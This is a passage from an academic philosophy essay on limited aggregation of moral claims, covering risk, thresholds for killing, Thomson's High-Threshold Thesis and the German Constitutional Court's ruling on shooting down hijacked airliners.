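| First step | The death against four of the limbs | The five limbs against 2.5 paraplegias |
| Second step | 100 paraplegias against the last limb and 398 fingers | The other 97.5 paraplegias against 390 fingers |
| Left over | 602 fingers | The death on one side, 610 fingers on the other |
| Ward to treat | Five limbs and 1,000 fingers | One death and 100 paraplegias |

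If the director begins with the death, she turns away from the dying man's ward after a hundred people facing paraplegia have joined him. The problem is her switch rather than her final choice. An agent who follows full aggregation would also treat the limbs and fingers, by 1,010 to 408 if a finger counts as 1, but that agent would have chosen the fingers from the start.

Van Gils and Tomlin's Principle of Net Addition holds that if equally strong claims join both groups, the group that gains more of them can't become less worth saving compared with the other. Sequential Claims-Matching violates this principle. In one of Horton's cases, a million people facing the loss of an arm join a dying person, and only twenty such people join an enormous number who will each lose a finger. Van Gils admits that his procedure then requires the agent to switch to saving the second group, and he is tempted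 to accept this. He suggests that the newcomers change the whole moral comparison, so the agent must match the claims again from scratch. But this only describes the procedure, and van Gils gives no reason why a group should lose because a million people facing a serious injury have joined it.

Hart calls the switch devastating and adopts the order in the right-hand column, which he calls Match by Closeness. An agent first cancels equal claims, then claims one level apart, then claims two levels apart. Newcomers' claims on the smaller or weaker side therefore cancel against similar claims before they can reach the strongest claim on the other side. He argues that this order is also easier to justify to the people who lose out, since it is better to tell someone that she will be paralysed because the hospital was saving others from paralysis than because it was saving their fingers.

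### Two winners that lose together

Avoiding the switch has a drawback, which appears when the director faces the same patients in two separate choices. She should save the five limbs rather than the dying man, and the thousand fingers rather than the hundred people facing paraplegia. But if administrators group the dying man with the paraplegia patients and the limbs with the fingers, then under Match by Closeness she should treat the dying man and the paraplegia patients, even though she should treat neither when the choices are separate.

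This violates Weak Additivity, which holds that when A beats B and C beats D, A and C together must also beat B and D together. Hart shows that a limited view can't satisfy this principle even by accepting the switch between wards, as Horton seems to have thought it could. Suppose the separate choices pair the patients differently. The director should save the dying man rather than the fingers, and prevent the paraplegias rather than save the limbs. Merging these pairs produces the same two wards as before. If she treats the ward with the limbs and fingers, she goes against these two verdicts, and if she treats the other ward, she goes against the earlier two.

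The proof uses only four verdicts about uniform groups, of the kind that make limited aggregation attractive, and needs no rule for mixed groups. Full aggregation avoids the inconsistency because its totals add. If T(A) is less than T(B) and T(C) is less than T(D), then T(A) + T(C) must be less than T(B) + T(D). The strongest-claim rule avoids it too. If the strongest claim in A exceeds any in B, and the strongest in C exceeds any in D, then the strongest in A and C together exceeds any in B and D together. Only limited aggregation, the position between these two, is vulnerable to it, because whether it counts a claim depends on the opposing claims.

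Horton, who also argues separately from risk, concludes that we should accept full aggregation. Hart thinks we should give up Weak Additivity, which fails in many ordinary cases. For example, a bookend is worth more with its pair, and a team with the better footballer in every position can still lose to a team that plays well together. In the wards, the dying man's presence affects whether the fingers matter, and the paraplegias affect whether the limbs can outweigh his death.

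In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer (2020) defends limited aggregation in a similar way. He balances claims against one another instead of summing them, and only if they are relevant to one another. Anyone with a strong claim can veto considering any type of claim too weak to be relevant to hers, if considering it would leave her claim unmet. This handles the examples well. The dying man can veto the thousand fingers, and the case for helping the ward with the hundred paraplegias is then clearly stronger. The dying person in the lifeboat case has no reason to veto the mild impairments, because counting them brings the boat. Steuwer replies to Horton that merging groups is no more troubling than the older objections about transitivity, since in both cases a claim's importance depends on its relation to others. Hart objects that Steuwer doesn't explain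 when Weak Additivity holds and when it fails, and that his view still allows a version of the switch.

Hart's explanation relies on dominance. When more and stronger claims join the dying man's ward, that ward gains in every respect, and turning away from it ignores the gain. When the paraplegias join the dying man and the fingers join the limbs, one side gains stronger claims and the other gains more of them, so neither addition dominates. This is a good reason to treat the switch between wards as the worse fault, and it makes Match by Closeness the most promising of these rules for mixed groups. But the bookend and footballer examples help less than Hart suggests. Two bookends do something together that neither does alone, whereas moving patients into the same ward doesn't change what any of them stands to lose. It changes only whether the rule counts their losses, and a critic who doubts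 the rule won't accept that as an independent reason for the result.

### Who puts the options together

Horton tries to show that giving up Weak Additivity is strange because it makes whether an agent may save someone's life depend on the length of her arms, which should not matter. In his example, an agent has one pair of buttons on her left, for saving the dying person or the five limbs, and another on her right, for preventing the paraplegias or saving the fingers. She may press one button in each pair. If her arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, she makes two separate choices and should save the limbs and then the fingers. If her arms were slightly longer, she could press two buttons together, and it would be permissible to save the dying person and prevent the paraplegias instead.

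Hart replies that it doesn't. The two choices are independent however she presses the buttons, because saving the limbs doesn't stop her from preventing the paraplegias, as it does in the merged wards. To make the buttons resemble the wards, we would have to wire them so that pressing the one for the limbs disabled the one for the paraplegias. She would then face a single choice even if she pressed the buttons an hour apart, because one decision would restrict the other.

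This deals with the arms, and it means that nobody can change the verdict merely by describing two independent choices as one. But someone who can actually link the options can still change it. Hart doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from his example. Suppose the director uses Match by Closeness and the administrators arrange the same patients in four ways:

| Arrangement | Whom the director treats |
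|---|---|
| Two choices: death or limbs, paraplegias or fingers | Limbs and fingers |
| Two choices: death or fingers, paraplegias or limbs | Death and paraplegias |
| One choice: death with paraplegias, or limbs with fingers | Death and paraplegias |
| One choice: death with fingers, or paraplegias with limbs | Death and fingers |

The arrangement determines who is treated, including whether the dying man lives. The change from the top row to the third is especially odd. With two separate choices, the director can treat any of four combinations of patients, and she picks the limb and finger patients. Merging the wards removes two of the combinations she didn't pick. Her original pick is still available, but she now picks the other remaining combination.

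An administrator who knew the director followed this rule could exploit it. The director would treat the thousand people with injured fingers rather than the hundred facing paraplegia. But if the administrator moved one dying patient into the paraplegia ward, the director would treat that ward instead, even if a billion fingers were at stake. So anyone campaigning for patients with a serious but non-fatal condition has a reason to attach a dying patient to the proposal, and opponents have a reason to demand separate votes. Full aggregation may require an agent to let people die for the sake of fingers or headaches, but rearranging the wards wouldn't change whom she treats.

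In practice, someone usually has to assemble the options. Tomlin thinks many health policy decisions are more like choosing which members of one large group to help than choosing between two fixed groups. Mann argues that limited aggregation can be extended to decisions of this kind. Even so, a shared budget links many of these decisions, because money spent on one treatment can't be spent on another. On Hart's test, a health service might therefore face one enormous choice each year rather than thousands of small ones, and its officials could get different answers depending on how they divided the budget.

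## How risk and repetition bring small benefits back

A health service that sets a budget, or a government that sets a speed limit, can often predict how many people its decision will harm but not who they will be. In Scanlon's transmission room, we know that Jones is the one in pain. Suppose instead that the station picks its technician by lot from a billion viewers, and that whoever it picks will suffer as Jones does. Each viewer gains an evening's pleasure and runs a one-in-a-billion risk of an hour of electric shocks. On the scale where a death counts as 100 and Jones's hour as 5, each viewer's expected harm is 0.000000005. Even if the evening's pleasure counts as only 0.00001, it is 2,000 times as large as the expected harm.

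The broadcast is good for everybody if we judge it ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand. If we judge it ex post, by who ends up harmed, we find that one person suffers an hour of agony so that others can watch football. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes ex ante contractualism as a rule to satisfy the strongest individual claim, where each claim depends on a policy's expected value for that person. He thinks contractualists would find its implications very hard to accept and should judge risky choices ex post, as Scanlon did.

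Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view, which is attractive because it lets the station tell each viewer that the broadcast was worth the risk to that viewer, without appealing to the total benefit. Frick adds a condition, the decomposition test, for policies that unfold in stages: the agent must be able to justify each stage at the time she carries it out. Even if all the viewers had agreed before the draw that nobody should ever interrupt a match, leaving Jones there once he is lying under the equipment is a new choice, and the station can't justify it to him.

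The test therefore depends on whether anyone can still step in. A station that installed a transmitter with no off switch would have no later choice to justify, so it would seem to pass, even though Jones would be in just as much pain.

### Driving to the pharmacy

Norcross compares five million headaches with five million one-in-a-million risks of death, using the everyday example of driving to the pharmacy for a painkiller. Each trip seems sensible, yet if five million people make one, about five will probably die, and the chance that none of them does is less than 1%.

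Norcross notes that most people see no duty to impose a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour. He asks whether this belief differs in any morally important way from the claim that enough headaches can justify a death. One possible difference is that nobody knows in advance whom the higher limit will kill. Norcross replies with two imaginary laws. One orders the execution of Fred and Barney, whose names were drawn a few minutes ago. The other orders officials to draw two names after the law passes and then execute those people. He thinks the timing of the draw obviously makes no difference.

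Frick's test can support Norcross's view of the two laws without condemning the speed limit. Both laws end with an official executing a known person, whereas no official ever has to decide what to do with the particular driver whom the higher limit will kill. Norcross's other point, that some victims of fast traffic never agreed to the risk or gained from it, is harder to answer. These victims include people who die from the extra air pollution without ever going near a car. An ex ante comparison still favours the drivers if each driver's convenience outweighs a bystander's tiny risk.

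Norcross's argument, like his chain from death to headaches, ranks outcomes. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, rebuilds the argument using only claims about what a person may do. A patient has swallowed poison, which will cause a headache and then death. One antidote is certain to save her life but leaves the headache. Another cures both, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing. The argument runs:

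1. A doctor may give one patient the riskier antidote.
2. If so, he may give it to any number of patients, one after another.
3. With enough patients, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches.
4. If it is wrong to bring about a certain pattern of benefits and losses, it is wrong to make that pattern nearly certain.
5. So the doctor may let one person die to cure 999,999,999 headaches.

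Parfit suggested that we can usually ignore a tiny chance, but not when we will take it very many times. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake when the risks are independent. If you wonder on Tuesday whether you left the gas on, your reason to go back depends on Tuesday's risk, not on how often you have taken the same risk before. He adds that if many small conveniences together aren't worth the combined risk, no single one is worth its own risk. This argument is persuasive for one person's conveniences, but applying it across different people assumes that their benefits and risks add up, which limited aggregation denies.

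An ex ante view can reject the fourth step. It allows the doctor to go ahead with the riskier antidote, because each patient is better off with it, but still forbids him to let a known person die to spare others headaches. Dougherty asks why it should matter to someone who is dying that the treatment was once likely to be good for her. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises the related objection that the ex ante view can't explain why we owe compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices.

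### Many low risks against one certain harm

Suppose we can either spare one person certain paralysis or spare five million others a one-in-a-million risk of death. If we compare prospects one person at a time, the first person's claim of 40 outweighs each of the others' claims of 0.0001, so we prevent the paralysis and about five people die.

In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar thinks that low risks should add up when the harms are similar. If one person faces a one-in-two risk of death, and each member of a crowd faces a one-in-ten-million risk, we should protect the crowd once it has more than five million members. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, likewise argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk to many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few. This seems right to me for deaths, because I find it hard to see why five people's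 deaths should matter less when the risk was spread across many people.

The alternative is to ask how likely it is that *someone* will die. In *Risking life and limb*, Otsuka (2015) treats this likelihood, rather than the probability for any particular person, as what makes a risky act wrong. Among the five million, the chance of at least one death is about 99.3%. If certain death has a strength of 100, a death discounted by this chance has a strength of 99.3, which outweighs the paralysis without the adding that Otsuka rejects. But a rule that never adds would also count the five expected deaths as one. If the other person faced certain death instead of paralysis, the rule would save that person rather than prevent the five expected deaths.

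In a draft that Dougherty quotes, Otsuka considers an exception for risks that are in a person's own interest. For those risks, we might give a victim's complaint less weight the less likely he in particular was to suffer. This would excuse the trips to the pharmacy, but it wouldn't cover people who die from breathing the exhaust fumes.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer would discount complaints only for objective risk, meaning real chance in the world rather than our ignorance of it. If the station has already drawn its technician and sealed the name in an envelope, one viewer is certain to suffer, and that viewer's complaint keeps its full strength even though nobody knows who it is. But Dougherty notes that experts disagree about whether everyday actions involve objective chance at all. If earlier events already determine which drivers will crash, Steuwer's view may forbid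 as much driving as the ex post view does.

### Horton's corridor

Horton uses repeated risks to argue that no form of limited aggregation is adequate. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, restates his argument with three cases, given here with a billion people in place of Wu's "zillion":

- **Single snap.** By snapping your fingers, you can cure one person's headache, with a one-in-a-billion chance that someone else dies.
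- **Mass snap.** By snapping your fingers, you can cure a billion headaches, but one random member of another billion people dies.
- **Corridor.** You walk past a billion buttons. Each one cures a different person's headache and gives somebody else one of the billion tickets in a lottery. At the end, a random draw picks one ticket, and its holder, if it has one, dies.

On the usual scale, each button prevents a headache worth 0.001 and imposes a risk worth 0.0000001, a ratio of ten thousand to one. But anyone who presses all the buttons hands out all the tickets, so somebody is certain to die. The argument is:

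1. You may make the single snap, since people take such risks whenever they drive to fetch someone an aspirin.
2. You may not make the mass snap, since no number of headaches outweighs a death.
3. Pressing a button is just like making the single snap, so you may press each button.
4. If you may press each button, you may press all of them.
5. If you may press all of them, you may bring about the same result at once with the mass snap.

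The first, third, fourth and fifth claims together contradict the second. Horton keeps those four and gives up limited aggregation.

One might hope to escape by being stricter about risk and refusing the single snap. Wu shows that this won't help, because the same steps cause trouble when every outcome is certain. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. An agent knows that she will face three choices between islands:

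| Day | She can save | Or she can save | She should save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | The arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | The fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | The life |

By Wednesday evening she has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The people she did not save have lost twice as many of each: two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers.

Wu answers that the argument mixes two ways of choosing over time. From the Immediate Perspective, as Wu calls it, an agent weighs only what is at stake in her current choice, which supports the third step. From the Planning Perspective, she compares whole sequences of choices by their final outcomes, which supports the fifth. Limited aggregation contradicts itself only if both perspectives apply to the same case.

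Other common beliefs also conflict with using both. It seems that a person must bear one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but needn't bear decades of pain to spare any number of people an hour each. Enough extra seconds add up to decades. (Wu's figure of 20,000 seconds comes to only five and a half hours, but 1.6 billion would fill fifty years.)

Horton objects to each perspective. If the agent follows the Immediate Perspective, she must reach the worse result in three steps, even though she would have to choose the better one if she could make every choice on Monday. If she follows the Planning Perspective, whom she saves on Monday may depend on whether her weak heart will last until Wednesday. Wu replies that each objection is an argument for the other perspective, so a defender of limited aggregation should pick one.

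That removes the contradiction, but an agent who follows the Immediate Perspective presses all billion buttons, and someone dies to spare others headaches. The Planning Perspective rules out that sequence, but only when one agent faces the whole corridor. If a billion people each press one button, just as a billion drivers might each make one trip, nobody's plan includes more than a one-in-a-billion risk.

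### Thresholds and ceilings

Another way to handle small risks is to ignore any probability below a threshold. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raised a problem for applying this idea to absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on killing the innocent. Suppose the ban applies only if the chance that a victim is innocent is at least 5%. Two apparent attackers each have a 4% chance of being innocent, so the rule lets a defender shoot either. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.84%, so the rule forbids shooting both if we treat that as a single act.

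*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists further problems with ignoring improbable possibilities. An agent's choice will depend on how the possibilities are divided up and described, since one risk above the threshold can become several below it. Below the threshold, she will also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a minor loss and an enormous one.

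Multiplying each outcome's value by its probability avoids these problems, but Lazar finds that it gives limited aggregation counterintuitive results. Suppose one person, Xavier, has a 99% chance of dying unless we help him, and we could cure *n* headaches instead. If he would die, the headaches don't count. If he would have survived anyway, they count in full. So the expected totals are

help Xavier: 0.99 × 100 = 99

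cure the headaches: 0.01 × 0.001 × *n* = 0.00001*n*

and just over 9.9 million headaches outweigh a 99% chance of death. A 1% chance that Xavier is safe is enough to remove the barrier.

Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that absolutists can nevertheless rely on orthodox expected utility theory. One way to make the two fit is to put a ceiling on what headaches can add up to. For illustration, let the value of curing *n* headaches be

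V(*n*) = 50*n* / (*n* + 50,000).

The first headache is still worth about 0.001, but each further one is worth less, and their total never reaches 50, however many there are. A death, at 100, always outweighs them, and so does any risk of death of at least one-half. Enough headaches can outweigh smaller risks, as common sense seems to require.

The ceiling also means that the doctor has to switch from the riskier antidote to the safe one after about 4.95 million patients, because curing one more headache is then worth less than avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of death. But the next patient could fairly ask why her headache matters less because he has already cured so many others. If a colleague took over and started counting from zero, she could have her headache cured.

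### People who may never exist

The choice between the two readings also matters when small chances are added up across many people, as with the one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion future lives. According to a *Summary* of Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, she discounts each person's claim by the probability that the decision will affect them. A project for the far future usually changes any one person's prospects very little. In this example, each of the trillion has a claim of only 0.0000001, which is too weak to count even against one living person's mild headache.

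This protects the 999 people whose deaths full aggregation would accept for the sake of the project. Unfortunately, it also excludes the claims of people alive today. Suppose a project would reduce the risk of human extinction this year by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, it would prevent eight deaths in expectation, worth 800 points. But each person's claim is again only 0.0000001, so on this ex ante reading we should cure the headache instead.

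An ex post reading can reverse both results. If we first ask which claims would count in the outcome where the project works, there are lives on both sides, so all of them are relevant. Multiplying by the probability afterwards gives 800 points for preventing extinction, which easily outweighs a headache. But it also lets the trillion future lives outweigh the 999 people alive today, so we would again sacrifice those 999.

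*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) proves that any theory of the value of uncertain prospects has one of three serious faults. Reckless theories recommend risking very great gains at arbitrarily long odds for an enormous prize. Timid theories would pass up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The rest deny that "better than" is transitive. The proof doesn't directly apply to people who limit aggregation only in deciding what we owe to others, and not in ranking outcomes, but they still have to decide what to do about such gambles.

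Another way to block the appeal to the trillion future people is to deny that they have claims, since only people whose well-being is at stake have them. If humanity dies out, the trillion will never exist, and it is doubtful that never existing lowers anyone's well-being. In that case, only people who will exist anyway have claims to the prevention of extinction. This argument doesn't depend on how we treat risk, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem. People who will be born whatever we do can still have claims against a danger we leave behind, such as badly buried nuclear waste. The argument also implies that the loss of all later generations gives nobody a complaint, so anyone who thinks that loss matters needs a reason that doesn't rest on claims.

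### What the ex post reading forbids

The ex post reading still prevents small benefits from adding up to outweigh a grave harm, while the ex ante reading prevents this only when someone faces a high risk of that harm. Lazar is willing to accept the weaker protection. He points out that people plant trees beside highways for their looks, although a driver will eventually die by hitting one. They also drive to the shops for popcorn and chocolate, and take painkillers that occasionally make a driver lose control. Common sense permits all of this, and he wants limited aggregation to permit it too.

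A strict ex post rule would allow most individual trips, because each is very unlikely to kill anybody. It would restrict the government much more, because the government can be almost certain that a year of such trips will kill someone. Officials couldn't justify the trees by their beauty or a higher speed limit by its convenience. They could justify having roads, since many people rely on them to reach food and medical care, and those claims are serious enough to count. But as Norcross says of the 50-mile-per-hour limit, the same argument applies to 40 and to 30. A government that judged ex post would have to keep lowering the limit until slower traffic itself caused deaths or harms nearly as serious.

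## Why a rule about rescue does not forbid killing

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, discusses a surgeon with five patients who will die unless they get new organs. He could save all five by cutting up a young man who has not agreed to it. Unlike a government that raises a speed limit, the surgeon would have to pick out a person and kill him. Thomson takes it as given that he may not.

The rules for comparing claims can't explain why. All six people stand to lose their lives, so each has a claim of strength 100. The numbers don't reflect that the surgeon would kill the young man but only fail to save the patients. Full and limited aggregation both favour operating, by 500 to 100. The strongest-claim rule also permits the operation, because all six claims are equal, and would do so even if the surgeon had only one patient. Refusing to add up claims therefore doesn't rule out killing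 an innocent person to save another.

Thomson faces the same problem from the other direction. She uses "claim" to mean a right against a particular person, and she measures a right's stringency by how bad it would be for its holder if that person infringed it. Suppose Alfred, who needs a heart, has a right that the surgeon save him. Alfred will die if the surgeon doesn't operate and the young man will die if he does, so their rights are equally stringent and the surgeon could toss a coin. Bert needs only a kidney, and losing one would be much less bad for the young man than dying would be for Bert. Bert's right would therefore outweigh the young man's, and the surgeon could take the kidney by force. Thomson finds both results unacceptable and concludes that the patients have no right to be saved, although she thinks it would be monstrous not to throw a life preserver to a drowning child.

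One could also answer that people have a right to be saved, but that it is weaker than the right not to be killed, even when the losses are the same. Either way, comparing losses is not enough to protect the young man without something further, such as a constraint against harming.

### Four combinations

Limiting aggregation and accepting a constraint are separate choices, so there are four possible positions. In the table, "kill" means doing what the surgeon would do, and the constraint has no exceptions.

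| View | Let one die to save five? | Kill one to save five? | Kill one to cure a billion headaches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation, no constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full aggregation with a constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Limited aggregation, no constraint | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limited aggregation with a constraint | Yes | No | No |

The top row is the view of a utilitarian like Norcross, who accepts the killing in both cases. Someone who holds the view in the second row might believe in fundamental rights, or think it matters whether an agent intends harm or uses someone as a means. Tomlin pointed out that this combination is possible, and adds that summing in rescue cases doesn't imply that the one person must kill herself, or let herself die, for the others.

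The agent in the third row will never kill anyone to cure headaches, but she will cut up the young man to prevent five deaths, because all five count.

The second and fourth rows give the same verdicts in all three cases, but the views still differ. If the agent could cure the billion headaches by leaving a dying person without help, full aggregation would require her to do it and limited aggregation would not. This difference doesn't appear when the agent would have to kill, because the constraint then forbids the act on both views.

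In *Two dogmas of deontology*, Norcross (2009) separates two objections that critics often treat as one when they appeal to the separateness of persons. The first is against adding up value across people to rank outcomes, and the second is against adding it up to decide what someone may do. People in the second row can reject both objections in rescue cases, because they object to the killing.

A constraint also needs an account of which killings it covers. In Thomson's version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five men, and a passer-by can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. She agrees with most people that he may turn it, since the trolley will do harm whatever he does and he would only be reducing the harm. Yet the surgeon would also save five people and kill one, so counting more carefully won't explain why the passer-by may act and the surgeon may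 not. Thomson thinks explaining this is a very hard problem for moral theory in general.

### When the constraint gives way

Many people who accept a constraint believe it can be overridden when enough is at stake. In the usual form of this view, as Alexander (2000) describes it in *Deontology at the Threshold*, an agent may not kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate. The act becomes permissible, or even mandatory, if it would save a large enough number.

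In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) describes Alexander's basic worry that such thresholds are arbitrary and that philosophers add them only to escape devastating counterexamples. If the threshold is a thousand lives, an agent must let 999 people die rather than kill one person, but may kill that person to save 1,000. Limited aggregation has a similar difficulty with its cutoff for relevant claims. Anyone who combines it with a threshold must therefore defend both how serious a harm must be to count and how much harm must be at stake to permit killing.

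Alexander counts lives, but a killing might prevent many other kinds of harm as well. Suppose the harm prevented must total at least 100,000 points, the equivalent of a thousand deaths. A gas leak has poisoned a whole region. Without treatment, 900 people will die and another 20 million will get a mild headache. Doctors can make an antidote for everyone, but only by killing one innocent man for his blood. The totals are:

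deaths: 900 × 100 = 90,000

headaches: 20,000,000 × 0.001 = 20,000

If everything counts, the total is 110,000 and the doctors may kill the man. Without the headaches, the total falls to 90,000 and they may not. So his life depends on whether a great many people's headaches can make up for a shortfall of a hundred deaths.

This is a strange result for a view that was supposed to make exceptions only for catastrophes. It is stranger still when no other lives are at stake, because 100 million headaches are enough to reach the threshold. On this view, an agent may not kill one person to save 999 lives, but she may kill him to cure a billion headaches, which is the case that made aggregation look so troubling in the first place.

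She could avoid this by leaving out the small harms. Kamm's principle of irrelevant utilities does this for rescue, and the same reasoning seems at least as strong for killing. If a headache is too trivial to weigh against saving a man's life, it is hard to see how it could help justify killing him.

It is harder to say whether paralysis should count. With the earlier cutoff of one-tenth, 2,500 cases of paralysis would reach the threshold and justify a killing. But the cutoff need not be the same for killing as for rescue. Most people who accept a constraint think it takes many more lives to justify killing someone than letting him die. They could consistently think it also takes graver harms, and count only deaths.

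In *Moral Lumps*, Brennan (2006) examines the limits on aggregation in theories of this kind and asks whether all goods and bads can be divided into smaller ones or added into larger ones. A threshold that sums everything depends on the assumption that they can. It treats 20 million headaches as interchangeable with 200 deaths, and someone who finds the killing in the gas case outrageous has good reason to deny that they are.

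### Thomson's rule against adding up gains

Thomson proposes a much stricter limit. She starts from the idea that an agent may infringe a right if those who gain would benefit sufficiently more from the infringement than the right-holder would from having the right respected. The more stringent the right, the larger the gain must be. It seems permissible to kick someone in the shin to save four lives, but saving four lives isn't enough to justify cutting up the young man.

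But the gain might consist of tiny satisfactions for many people, which Thomson thinks could not justify even the kick. She therefore suggests that an agent may infringe a right only if at least one person's gain would be large enough to justify the infringement *by itself*. Adding more people who gain the same amount makes no difference. In her words, "where claims are concerned, the numbers do not count." She calls this view the High-Threshold Thesis.

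If gᵢ is what person i would gain, whether a threshold on total gains is met depends on Σ gᵢ, whereas whether Thomson's is met depends only on the largest gᵢ. Under Thomson's threshold, saving one life is enough to justify causing someone a little pain, but sparing billions of people a comparable pain is not, because no single person would gain enough.

The thesis has its most striking results when the right is very stringent. Thomson thinks it is clear that nothing an agent could do for one person would justify killing another. On her thesis, it follows that the agent may not kill, however many people this would save. The same goes for blinding someone or cutting off his legs. Thomson thinks an agent may not do these things to save one life, so on her thesis the agent may not do them to save a billion.

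The three ways of counting give these verdicts on killing one innocent person, with the threshold and cutoff from the gas example:

| What the killing would achieve | Sum everything | Sum only relevant claims | Thomson's thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save five lives | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Save 900 lives and prevent 20 million headaches | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cure a billion headaches | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
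| Prevent 2,500 cases of paralysis | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Save 2,000 lives | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Thomson's thesis also covers chances of a gain. She thinks a good enough chance of saving a life can justify the kick even if the person dies anyway, so she measures a gain by how good it would be and how much more likely the agent makes it. But she still requires one person's gain to be large enough on its own, so a one-in-a-billion chance of life for each of a trillion people would not justify the kick, let alone a killing.

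Thomson knows that some people get nervous when billions of lives are at stake. She suspects they feel that a person ought to volunteer to die if this would save so many. She says that perhaps he ought to, but that this wouldn't entitle anyone to kill him if he refused. Similarly, she believes that people ought to give blood, but that nobody may take it by force.

This is a good answer to people who reason from a duty to volunteer. It is less convincing against Alexander's threshold, because someone can believe that a right may be infringed to prevent a billion deaths without having any view about what its holder ought to do. Thomson seems to recognize that many readers will reject her thesis, and she says she will not rely on it later in the book. She insists only that anyone who rejects it must find some other limit on how thinly the gains can be spread, since "surely it is on no view permissible"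 to kill someone to spare billions a minor headache. Norcross has since defended a view on which such a killing is permissible.

Thomson limits her thesis to rights. In a footnote, she allows that numbers arguably count in "mere distribution", where an agent only decides whom to benefit. So she could send a lifeboat to the larger group and still refuse to kill one person to save a million others. The agent in the third row of the first table never adds up headaches but would kill one person to save two.

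### Hijacked airliners

Germany's highest court had to decide whether a statute could permit the state to kill innocent people to save others. The Aviation Security Act of January 2005 let the Minister of Defence order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon against human lives. The armed forces first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft, and the minister could give the order only if nothing else would avert the danger.

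The attacks of 11 September 2001 were one reason for the law. Another was an incident in January 2003, when an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the provision void for two reasons. The federal government had no power to pass it, because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in response to disasters and grave accidents. Killing the innocent people on board would also violate their right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity.

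The second ground matters most here. The constitution lets parliament limit the right to life by statute, but it allows no limits on human dignity. The Court reasoned that the passengers and crew are already helpless in the hijackers' hands. If the state shoots them down, it too treats them as "mere objects", because it kills them as a means of saving others and decides on its own whether they will live.

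The Court considered several replies:

- **They consented by boarding.** The Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- **They are doomed anyway.** It answered that the constitution protects a person's life and dignity however little time she has left, and that officials will usually be unable to establish that she is doomed.
- **They have become part of the weapon.** It held that this denies that they are human beings.
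- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** It agreed that the state has this duty, but held that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means.

Numbers scepticism can't explain the judgment, even though none of this reasoning depends on how many people are on the plane or on the ground. If the hijackers are certain to crash the plane, each passenger loses a few minutes of life if it is shot down, while each person in the target building loses decades if it isn't. Pairwise comparison therefore favours shooting it down, as does either form of aggregation.

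Uncertainty about the crash does not change this much. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the plane will crash into the building and kill everyone in both, and a 30% chance that it will land safely. Each passenger's claim not to be shot down then has a strength of 30, and each office worker's claim to be protected has a strength of 70. The strongest-claim rule favours shooting the plane down whenever a crash is more likely than not. So the Court needed a constraint to reach its result, and no limit on aggregation could have replaced it.

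The Court held that shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one with only attackers on board, would not violate dignity. For an aircraft carrying only attackers, it did weigh lives against each other, and it found the shooting proportionate, partly because the attackers could avoid it at any time by giving up their plan. It still struck down that part of the provision, because the federal government had no power to enact it. The Court confined its ruling to deployments outside war and left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway.

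It also left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying the state and its legal order, because the Act was not about such attacks. This leaves room for something like a threshold, although it would depend on the danger to the state rather than the number of deaths.

It is less clear how much the Court relied on uncertainty. A pilots' association told the judges that interceptors can learn very little about what is happening on board and that the hijackers' aims usually remain speculative until the end. The man over Frankfurt turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after getting the phone call he wanted. The Court said that a law could not authorize killing innocent people in a hopeless situation, "especially when such uncertainties exist". But its main answer to the claim that the passengers are doomed would apply even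 if everyone knew they were.

The description of the passengers as a means is open to doubt. The surgeon's plan depends on the young man's organs, but a pilot who shoots down an airliner doesn't need the passengers. Shooting it down would work just as well if it were empty. In this respect the pilot is closer to the passer-by at the trolley switch than to the surgeon. Someone who would turn the trolley could still oppose the shooting, but would need a reason other than that it uses people as a means.

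Lawyers have objected to how much the Court decided. *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* (Lepsius 2006) points out that the Court could have stopped once it found that the federal government lacked the power to pass the law. Parliament could have fixed that by amending the constitution, but no amendment may touch human dignity. Had the Court relied only on the right to life, lawmakers could have argued that they were choosing the lesser evil. The judgment ruled out that argument because dignity is all-or-nothing. *Shooting Down Hijacked Airplanes?*, another comment on the judgment, also discusses this "absolutization" of dignity.

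Lepsius is equally struck by how little the Court said about the state's duty to protect the people on the ground, since he can't imagine a better case for discussing it. He still welcomes the judgment's protection of individual rights against collective security. But in his view, the Court denied parliament the right to make tragic choices. A minister who faces such a choice will have to make it without a law that permits the shooting.

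## Whether adding up benefits drove historical atrocities

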